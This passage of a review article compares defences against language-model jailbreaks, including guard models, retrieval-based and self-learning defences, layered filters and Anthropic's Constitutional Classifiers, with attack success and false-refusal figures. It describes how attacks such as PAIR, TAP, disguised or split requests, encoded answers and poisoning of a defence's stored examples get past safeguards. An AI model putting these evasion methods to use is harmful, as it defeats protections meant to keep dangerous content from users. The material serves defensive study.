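Designers of defences can fairly argue that most real attackers, unlike a research team, don't know which defence they face, can't see its scores and won't send hundreds of prompts. Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who learns only the final outcome of each attempt, which is closer to what a customer of a commercial service would see.

A filter can also stop casual misuse even if an expert could get past it. Prompt Guard, for instance, blocked jailbreaks collected from real use but did poorly against new ones. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks, but only as a limited part of a wider defence.

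However, a defence adds only modestly to the attacker's effort. When the search attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. On GPT-5 Mini, it needed 58 without a defence and up to 110 with one. The extra queries may discourage someone typing prompts by hand, but they make little difference to a program. They could matter more if the operator suspended accounts after repeated suspicious prompts, which none of these tests allowed. Some newer defences learn from an attack while it is under way.

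Attackers' ignorance of a defence protects it less than the reply suggests. The contestants got past all the defences without knowing about them, and MELON failed in 76% of cases against a search that had no information about it. Not every attacker needs skill or patience either, because once one person has found a prompt that works, others can copy it until the operator notices.

How much adaptive attacks matter depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. A tutoring service that wants to spare students rude answers can reasonably judge a filter by the attacks it sees every day. If the danger is help with a biological weapon, one patient and well-informed attacker may be enough, so the filter should be judged by how well it stops attacks tailored to it.

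## Why do defences tuned to known attacks fail on new ones?

Defences tuned to known attacks often fail on new ones because they learn what those attacks look like, and the same harmful request can take a very different form. This can happen even when nobody is targeting the defence, because people keep inventing jailbreaks for all kinds of models, and some look unlike anything in the defence's training data. Researchers call this distribution shift. It is a milder problem than an adaptive attack, in which the attacker chooses prompts for their ability to get past the defence.

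Several recent defences address the problem by learning from the attacks used against them. They adapt quickly to variants of a known attack, but there is little evidence that they stop a new kind of attack the first time it is used.

### What does a filter learn from its examples?

Suppose a firm trains a simple filter on a collection of attacks, most of which use role play. The filter gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones. It then adds up the weights of the words in a prompt. These figures are invented:

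| Word | Harmful prompts with the word | Harmless prompts with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretend | 90% | 1% | ln 90 = 4.50 |
| forge | 4% | 1% | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| function | 1% | 5% | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

With a threshold of 3, the filter catches about 90% of the training attacks and flags about 1% of the harmless prompts. It blocks a role-play prompt about forging a passport, which scores 5.89, but lets through the same request disguised as a programming task, which scores −0.22. It also blocks a harmless role play about baking, which scores 4.50.

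The filter has mostly learned to detect role play, because that was the best clue in its training data. Real guard models can use much subtler clues, but their training also rewards any clue that separates the two sets of examples, even one unrelated to harm.

A test on prompts held back from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, since most of those attacks would use role play too. Separate datasets can also share a source. One large collection of jailbreaks from real users, often called DAN after its best-known script, supplied prompts for the tests by Wang and colleagues and for two of the defences described below.

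The firm's threshold is also too high to catch a plain question about forging a passport, which scores 1.39. A threshold of 1 would catch it and flag only about 2% of harmless prompts, but it would catch almost no extra training attacks, so the firm had no reason to choose it. No sensible threshold would catch the programming version, which scores lower than a prompt with none of the three words.

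### How much do guard models lose on new attacks?

Wang and colleagues tested guards on nine attacks from five families. This table shows the percentage of attack prompts that three of the guards let through when screening prompts for Llama-3-8B. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Family | Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Jailbreaks from real users | 0 | 3 | 1 |
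| Optimised | GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| | AutoDAN | 42 | 2 | 1 |
| Model-generated | LLM-Fuzzer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | TAP | 94 | 6 | 7 |
| Disguised | DrAttack | 94 | 50 | 36 |
| | Harmful requests in Bengali | 100 | 80 | 35 |
| Multi-turn | ActorAttack | 99.5 | 76 | 74 |
| | X-Teaming | 100 | 98 | 96 |

Prompt Guard's results for LLM-Fuzzer and TAP show that a defence can stop new prompts of a familiar kind and still miss a new kind. Prompt Guard stopped all the prompts from LLM-Fuzzer, which alters templates that people wrote, but it let through almost all of those from TAP, whose attacker model composes its own.

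WildGuard and GuardReasoner did much better on TAP when used as harm detectors, but they still missed many requests that were split into pieces or written in Bengali. The multi-turn results are weaker evidence about generalisation, because each message may be harmless on its own. Wang and colleagues don't separate attacks that resemble a guard's training data from those that don't, so their figures show that coverage is uneven but don't explain exactly why.

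A more direct test is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Most of the new prompts present a request as academic research, business or some other professional task. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

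The drop in accuracy exaggerates how much worse some guards did on the new prompts, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The estimates below, calculated from the published totals, give accuracy on harmful prompts alone. They are ranges, mainly because Young doesn't say how each guard treated the 10 new harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

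| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 83–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

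The three best guards really did perform much worse. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell 26 points, but it caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of that drop comes from the different mix of prompts.

Young argues that guards should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may suit real use because its performance dropped least on new attacks. But it also wrongly blocked 25.7% of harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught about as many of the new attacks and wrongly blocked only about 12% of harmless prompts. It looks like the better choice despite its larger drop, because what matters to an operator is how well a guard does on new attacks.

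The losses may have occurred because the guards were trained on some of the public prompts, or on others like them, and Young acknowledges that the test can't distinguish these explanations. Some of the new prompts are also debatable. One published example asks which security measures protect against social engineering, which many people would want a model to answer. The researcher who wrote the new prompts was looking for weaknesses, and with only 145 of them, the margin of error is about eight points. A loss of more than 30 points is too large to be chance, but another set of new prompts could give quite different figures.

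A guard whose accuracy is stable under small changes may still fail on new attacks. When Young put the test prompts into seven different instruction templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as evidence that it understands harm. Yet its accuracy fell more than any other tested guard's on the new prompts.

Two guards also sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it, a failure that a simple count of missed attacks would not show. Nemotron Safety did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to block. Users wouldn't normally see a guard's output, but a program that only checks it for the word "unsafe" might let the prompt through.

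Guards can fail on new subject matter as well as new disguises. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards on content from eight domains and found that each did well in some domains and poorly in others. Bedrock Guardrail's F1 scores, for example, ranged from 28 to 80. A guard's results were more consistent within a domain, so an operator can learn a fair amount from a small test on its own kind of traffic.

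### Can training on one attack help against another?

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, trained a defence on some attacks and tested it on others. Their defence has three parts:

1. A small classifier decides whether a prompt is safe. Safe prompts go straight to the target model.
2. For an unsafe prompt, a guard model writes a replacement that summarises the task, lists the risks and tells the target model how to respond. The target model doesn't see the original.
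3. A third model scores the answer for safety from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the guard writes a new replacement with its earlier failures in view.

During training, the system stores each replacement with the answer it produced and its score. The guard then learns from pairs of better and worse replacements. Li and colleagues describe this as attack and defence evolving together, but their training procedure updates only the defence. The attack prompts came from GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own collection of jailbreak strategies. Both methods targeted a single model, Qwen-7B.

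They then tested the defence on three attacks that it hadn't trained on and on six other target models. This table shows the percentage of attack prompts that the classifier wrongly labelled safe. The ranges cover all the target models tested.

| Attack | Qwen3Guard | Classifier trained on GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo | Same classifier after training on TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.6–1.3 | 0–0.3 | 0.6 |
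| AutoDAN-Turbo | 22.8–48.4 | 4.1–10.6 | 1.9–7.5 |
| AutoDAN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 10.6–33.8 | 9.1–19.4 | 0.6–1.6 |
| TAP | 8.8–11.9 | 15.3–19.4 | 0.6–1.6 |

The classifier did well on some attacks it hadn't trained on, but unfamiliar attacks aren't always hard to detect, and Qwen3Guard also caught every AutoDAN prompt. On TAP, the classifier did worse than Qwen3Guard with all seven target models until it had trained on TAP. That training helped almost as much against PAIR. Because TAP is an extension of PAIR, this shows only that learning carries over between closely related attacks.

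The rest of the defence stopped some prompts the classifier missed. On four open models, one round cut PAIR's success rate from 27–54% to 6–9% and TAP's from 14–59% to 1–9%. A second round usually reduced these rates further.

Li and colleagues don't report a false positive rate. They measured how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model on 200 AlpacaEval prompts, and the defence lowered this rate by only 1–3 percentage points. However, the harmless training prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that style of prompt as safe, just as the toy filter learned to recognise role play as harmful. They didn't test borderline requests such as those in OR-Bench. Nor did they measure ordinary answers after the extra training on TAP, which might have made the classifier flag more harmless prompts.

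In the published comparison with other defences, adding SelfDefend supposedly raised PAIR's success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2% to 46%. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make more attacks succeed, so those figures may instead show how often SelfDefend missed an attack.

EvoDefense doesn't keep learning while in use. In the tests, its guard and classifier stayed fixed and had no access to the stored examples. An operator would have to collect examples of a new attack and retrain the models.

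### Does it help to look up past attacks?

A defence can avoid retraining by storing known attacks in a database and retrieving those most similar to each new prompt. Rapid Response, which Wang and colleagues include in their survey, was an early attempt in 2024 to stop a jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which searches a database of known attacks for ones similar to the prompt. A model then uses them to infer the request behind the prompt and the strategy that disguises it. KG-DF, by contrast, retrieves facts about harms. An operator can add a new attack to RAD's database without retraining anything, and can adjust how readily RAD refuses.

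According to *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, which accompanies the paper, the database has 10,991 records built from 892 harmful requests. Each record contains a plain request, a jailbreak based on it, an analysis of the jailbreak and some guidance. An embedding model finds the closest records.

RAD substantially reduced the success of PAIR and of PAP, which uses persuasion techniques, and refused few harmless requests. The harmful requests in the test weren't in the database, so RAD wasn't just recognising the same questions. But 1,995 of the database's records came from PAIR, and others came from PAP. The results therefore show that RAD can recognise a known method applied to a new request, but they don't show whether it can recognise a new method.

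*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a related defence that shows the target model examples of safe responses to similar attacks. It investigates whether a few examples are enough to stop an attack, and whether the search can find examples of the right attack among many others. Any such defence depends on both conditions, and neither can hold for an attack until someone has noticed it and added an example.

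### What happens if the defence collects its own examples?

GuardrailAgent automates the collecting. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, gave it separate stores of jailbreak prompts, strategies and responses:

1. It compares a new prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and blocks it if the closest three are similar enough.
2. If the prompt passes, a model compares it with summaries of the attack strategies in 30 research papers.
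3. If it passes again, the target model answers. A second agent compares the answer with about 900 responses to earlier jailbreaks.
4. If the second agent flags the answer, the system blocks it and adds the prompt to the first store.

It also searches regularly for new datasets and papers. Summaries of strategies should generalise better than stored prompts, because many prompts can use the same strategy.

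GuardrailAgent detected 93–94% of jailbreak prompts aimed at three older models, compared with 69–73% for Llama Guard 4. However, its stores already contained at least six of the ten test attacks in some form. The prompt store had examples from GCG and PAIR, and the strategy store had papers on GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP. The other two of the six were role-play scripts from the DAN collection, which also supplied part of the prompt store. GuardrailAgent still caught only 70–77% of PAIR prompts. PAIR's attacker model can word each attempt differently, so a defence with information about the method may still miss the next prompt.

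A second test is more informative because GuardrailAgent started with no stored knowledge and learned only from attacks that the second agent caught. Its average detection rate on incoming prompts rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It detected nearly 100% of attacks that reuse a template, such as AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, after only a few examples, but did much worse on TAP and PAIR.

Changing the wording didn't help attackers much. Chang and colleagues replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms until the prompts no longer resembled the stored ones or 20 rounds had passed. About 16% got past the prompt store, but only 3% also got past the check on strategies. This suggests the summaries help with variants, although swapping synonyms is a weak way to disguise a prompt.

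GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. A language model wrote these prompts, mostly as ordinary instructions, so the rate on borderline requests could be higher. The checks also took about seven seconds before the target model could answer and nearly four seconds afterwards.

### Can a defence learn general rules from its failures?

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, store rules instead of examples. Their defence, SED, is for agents as well as chatbots and doesn't change the target model's weights. It learns in four steps:

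1. After each exchange, a judge decides whether the target model did something harmful and, if so, what went wrong. In the tests, the judge was the same model as the target.
2. If there was harm, a model writes one or more rules. Each states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
3. Another step merges each new rule with similar ones or groups specific rules under a more general one.
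4. For each later prompt, SED finds the three rules closest in meaning, with at most two from the same group. It adds them to the target model's instructions, along with the more general rules above them.

Le and colleagues tested SED on HarmBench with attackers that revised their prompts in response to the defended model. They added its parts one at a time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are attack success rates in percent:

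| Version | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Recalls past successful attacks | 42.3 | 19.7 |
| Turns them into rules | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Also merges and groups the rules | 17.8 | 7.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from recalling past attacks, but rules clearly help further. A rule can cover many differently worded attacks, while a stored attack mainly helps with prompts that resemble it. Llama Guard 3 barely affected AutoDAN-Turbo, which still succeeded 97.9% of the time, and reduced X-Teaming's success rate only to 39.9%.

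These tests show how well SED learns to resist an attack while that attack continues. SED started each benchmark with no rules and learned them from the same attacks used to score it. Most of the successful AutoDAN-Turbo attacks came early, when SED had few rules. In another test on GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues stopped SED from learning after the first 100 harmful goals. X-Teaming's overall success rate was 13.4%, compared with 9.4% when SED kept learning and 23.4% with no defence. The rules therefore carried over to new goals, but the attack method was still the same.

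A stronger test would let SED learn from one attack and then test it on a very different one without further learning. The main experiments don't include this, and SED never carries rules from one benchmark to another. Le and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse on attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures, because it may have no relevant rule or may fail to retrieve one it has.

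SED also can't write a rule until an attack has succeeded, which makes it a poor fit where a single success could do great harm. An operator can reduce this problem by loading rules from known attacks in advance, but those rules would still cover only attacks that someone had already seen.

The rules did limited damage to harmless use. With rules learned from harmful prompts, the target model answered 96.0% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 97.6%. On harmless agent tasks from AgentHarm, the score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. The score dropped further, to 63.1%, when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks. Some of these tasks involved steps that looked suspicious on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge classified them as harmful, and SED wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate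 tasks.

### Could an attacker corrupt the store?

Any defence that learns from its users gives attackers a way to influence it. An attacker might try to make the defence refuse harmless requests by getting ordinary wording stored as an example of an attack. They might also try to add misleading guidance that makes a later attack look acceptable. This could be especially effective if a model reads the stored text, because the text could contain instructions for it.

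Le and colleagues cite earlier research showing that poisoned memories can compromise agents that learn from experience, and that the effects can last across sessions. Mistakes by SED's judge can produce a bad rule even without an attacker. Someone who understood those mistakes could cause them deliberately, for instance by submitting many legitimate requests that look harmful. If all customers shared the same rules, one person could make the service worse for everyone.

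GuardrailAgent's store of jailbreaks already contains harmless prompts. Chang and colleagues found that one false positive, a request for a debugging exercise, matched a stored prompt that asks the model to act as a coding mentor. Another, a request for a day's itinerary in Rome, matched a stored prompt for planning an adventure trip. Both stored prompts came from the DAN collection, which evidently includes some ordinary role play.

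GuardrailAgent could be fairly easy to corrupt deliberately, because it finds new datasets by searching a public website for relevant titles and ranking the results by likes and downloads, with no human review. An attacker could publish a dataset of ordinary prompts labelled as jailbreaks and inflate its popularity. Chang and colleagues tested attempts to manipulate the agent through the prompt, but not through its stores.

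RAD's database is less exposed if its operator chooses what to add, but a mistake could be hard to undo because the published version doesn't record where each row came from. An operator who found a source unreliable couldn't simply remove its rows. EvoDefense had no access to its stored examples during the tests, so a corrupted example could affect it only through later training.

An operator could take some straightforward precautions, such as recording the source of every entry, keeping each customer's entries separate, and testing a new rule on a large set of harmless requests before using it. Human review would also help, but it slows down the response to a new attack, and privacy protections can limit what reviewers see. When GuardrailAgent learns from users, it keeps only summaries or embeddings of their prompts, and a reviewer can't tell from an embedding whether the original prompt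 was an attack.

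## Do several defences together hold better than one?

Several defences together can stop more attacks than the best one alone, but the gain is often smaller than you would expect from their separate scores, and the combination wrongly refuses more harmless requests. The gain from a second defence depends on how many attacks it catches that the first one misses. The best-documented layered systems have withstood thousands of hours of human attacks with only partial failures, though automated attacks have been more successful.

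### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack has to get past both. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. But a prompt that fools one filter is often more likely to fool the other. The general formula is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of attacks. That is better than 10%, but more than five times the figure for independent errors.

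False alarms accumulate if any one filter can block a request. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, two filters block almost 4% of harmless requests and seven block 13%. If the errors of two filters have a correlation of 0.5, the pair blocks about 3%. Overlap therefore reduces the false alarms that a second filter adds, as well as its benefit.

An operator could instead block only what both filters flag. If the filters' errors were independent, the false positive rate would fall to 0.04%, but 19% of attacks would get through because an attack would need to fool only one filter.

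The formula applies to a fixed set of prompts. An adaptive attacker searches for prompts that both filters miss, so a correlation measured on old attacks can make the pair look stronger than it is.

### Do real safeguards miss the same attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Five were black-box: a perplexity filter, a statistic that flags odd-looking tokens, a guard model, an added prompt that encourages refusal, and a version of SmoothLLM. The other two were probes, small classifiers that read the target model's activations. They ran an automated search three times. The search had information on which safeguards it faced and typically tried about 720 prompts for each of 100 harmful goals.

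| Defence | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| Guard model | 3 |
| SmoothLLM version | 65 |
| Each of the other five alone | 72–75 |
| All except the guard model | 57 |
| All seven | 2 |

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. The other six defences together did somewhat better than the best of those six alone, but none of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than the stronger defence in the pair.

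Most of the safeguards rarely blocked anything. The perplexity filter stopped every prompt with a gibberish suffix but none of the fluent ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard, this filter and one of the probes let them all through. Their outcomes had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared which goals the search achieved against each safeguard separately. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, so most of the overlap is explained by some harmful goals being easier to achieve with this model. The results therefore don't show that any two safeguards share a particular weakness.

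Separate tests of the six weaker safeguards overestimated their combined strength. On 47% of goals, the search beat every one of the six when each was tested alone, but it beat all six together on 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, though chance in the search could explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on only about 67% of goals, seven points below a single run, given a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs. The predicted success rates for the four pairs of safeguards were too low by a similar amount, seven to nine points.

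The false refusals are better evidence that the safeguards interact. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The full system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards alter the prompt, which changes what the rest of the system receives. The full system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, so its ASR of 2% has little practical value. The guard model alone had an ASR of 3% and refused 26 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

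Relying on one strong layer is also risky. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second attack, which worked much like PAIR and typically made only 24 attempts per goal. It got harmful answers past the guard model on 19% of goals, compared with 3% for the larger search. The guard made little difference to this attack, which succeeded on only 22% of goals with no defence. The comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because searches against a defended system started from prompts that had been developed without a defence.

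### Which combinations did best?

Luo and Han made the broadest comparison of combined defences. They tested 15 defences of three kinds: guards that check the prompt, text added to the prompt, and guards that check the answer. They measured the average reduction in attack success rate (ASR) across five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

Their results allow a rough test of whether the guards make independent errors. If they did, the share of attacks that get past a combination would equal the product of the shares that get past each guard alone. This table compares that product with the measured result. All figures are percentages of the attacks that succeeded with no defence, and "OSS" is their label for a guard with 20 billion weights.

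| Guards | Text checked | Surviving the best guard alone | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, WildGuard | Prompt | 20 | 9 | 13 |
| Prompt Guard, WildGuard, OSS | Prompt | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard | Answer | 29 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | Answer | 29 | 3 | 13 |

Every combination did better than its best member, but worse than it would have if its defences failed independently. The gap was largest for the three guards that checked answers, and adding GuardReasoner to the other two helped little. All three look for harmful content, so they are likely to miss similar answers. Prompt Guard looks for signs of an attack instead, so it complements a harm detector better than would be expected from its weak scores alone.

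Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities:

| Priority | Checks on the prompt | Added text | Checks on the answer | Reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard, OSS | Safety reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97% | −9% | 2.2 s |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard, OSS | None | Llama Guard, WildGuard | 95% | −8% | 0.5 s |
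| Low memory use | Prompt Guard, WildGuard | None | None | 87% | −10% | None |

They then tried these combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a different set of harmful goals. ASR fell by similar amounts, between 85% and 100%. The two larger combinations wrongly refused 7–8% of the safe questions in XSTest, and the smallest refused 1.2%.

The smallest combination lowered answer quality on everyday instructions by 6% on GPT-5.4 mini and 10% on Gemini. Because it only blocks prompts, the loss must come from refusals, which implies that it blocked far more of these instructions than of XSTest's alarming-sounding questions. These results are hard to reconcile, so an operator should check how often the combination refuses prompts in its own traffic before choosing it.

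The reductions are also weak evidence of how the combinations would fare against adaptive attackers. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, included no multi-turn attacks and didn't tailor any attack to a combination.

### What if the attacker gets ten tries?

A firm without extra guard models can have the target model check its own answers. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a defence with three parts:

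1. It puts markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, a method called spotlighting.
2. It adds a safety reminder after the message.
3. It shows the finished answer to the same model in a new context, without the user's prompt, and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model considers it harmful.

The attacker was another language model, which had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful goals. It saw the replies but didn't know the defence's design. Bayoumi and colleagues measured false refusals on XSTest. All figures are percentages.

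| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR, ten tries | Qwen2.5-7B: FPR | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| All three parts | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

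The combination had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but it still failed on nearly half the goals with Qwen. When the attacker had ten tries against Llama, the combination's advantage over Self-Reminder could be due to chance.

Combining two defences that act on the prompt gave little extra protection. On Qwen, spotlighting and the reminder together had an ASR of 18.3% on fixed prompts, against 20.3% for spotlighting alone. Checking the answer as well cut the ASR to 9.7%. The check also caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Using only the answer check might therefore be better for Qwen, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test this. On Llama, the changes to the prompt provided most of the protection but also caused most of the false refusals.

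Bayoumi and colleagues note that when the attacker achieved a goal against spotlighting on Qwen, it also achieved that goal against Self-Reminder 73% of the time. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 60%, because Self-Reminder failed on 60% of all goals, and the correlation between the two defences' failures is only about 0.3. The two defences had similar weaknesses, but combining them achieved little mainly because each was weak against this attacker.

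An earlier version of the defence failed for a different reason. It used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, so that ordinary requests could skip the extra steps. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, so they skipped those steps too, and they accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented layered defence from industry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions in a field (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because someone without expertise would need many detailed and reliable answers to build such a weapon.

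The training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. Explaining school chemistry is on the permitted side, for example, and obtaining restricted chemicals is on the other. The process has four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes questions and answers that cover both sides of the list.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or disguise them with known jailbreak methods.
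3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known methods.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results, together with a large collection of harmless text. One checks the prompt and the other checks the answer.

Like the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the answer classifier gives a score after every token. The score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. Both classifiers need only text, so this is a black-box defence, though few firms could afford to train it on this scale. Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the written rules and generating new examples.

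Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The participants knew the system's general design and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten specific questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level, so the prototype leaked a good deal of information. Many of these attacks asked for something milder or produced very long answers that happened to satisfy the automated grader.

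The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers. They tested it on a large set of jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from its training data. The ASR fell from 86% with no classifiers to below 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. However, the human attackers had tried to break only the prototype, so the practical version's low ASR comes from static attacks.

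Sharma and colleagues also compared what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of the human attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%. Then adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%, stopping about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded.

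The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers, which testing a classifier alone would not have revealed. One attack appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but it worked because the system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text.

### Reading the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited defences which check the prompt and the answer separately. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces within a longer text. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

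These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. A disguise can therefore make the answer less useful, but the large gap between the two results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that does less damage.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it. This took more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first and sends about 10% to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads only to a second check. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, to avoid the kind of failure that Bayoumi and colleagues had with their first design.

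Both of these systems read only text. The first stage of the final version is a probe that reads Claude's activations as it answers, so this version isn't a black-box defence. When the probe flags an exchange, a text classifier also checks it, and the system combines the two scores. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. In this table, an attack is a serious success if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

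| System | Black-box? | Relative computing cost | Serious successes | Attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Yes | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Yes | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Yes | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | No | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

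No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attacks. The evidence that it is harder to break than the others is weak, because serious successes were rare. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious successes on average, and would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. The evidence that the final system reduces cost is much stronger.

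Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported a year earlier. But the system with separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the newer comparison, so most of the improvement didn't come from the probe or from reading the whole exchange.

The probe provides some of the best evidence for combining different kinds of defence. On about 7,000 stored attacks, its scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, the attacks were static. The probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna gave almost no protection against a search that took them into account, though those probes were trained much more simply than this one.

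A firm with access only to text could still copy the two-stage version, which costs about a quarter as much as separate classifiers. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a fully automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

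### How well do current safeguards hold?

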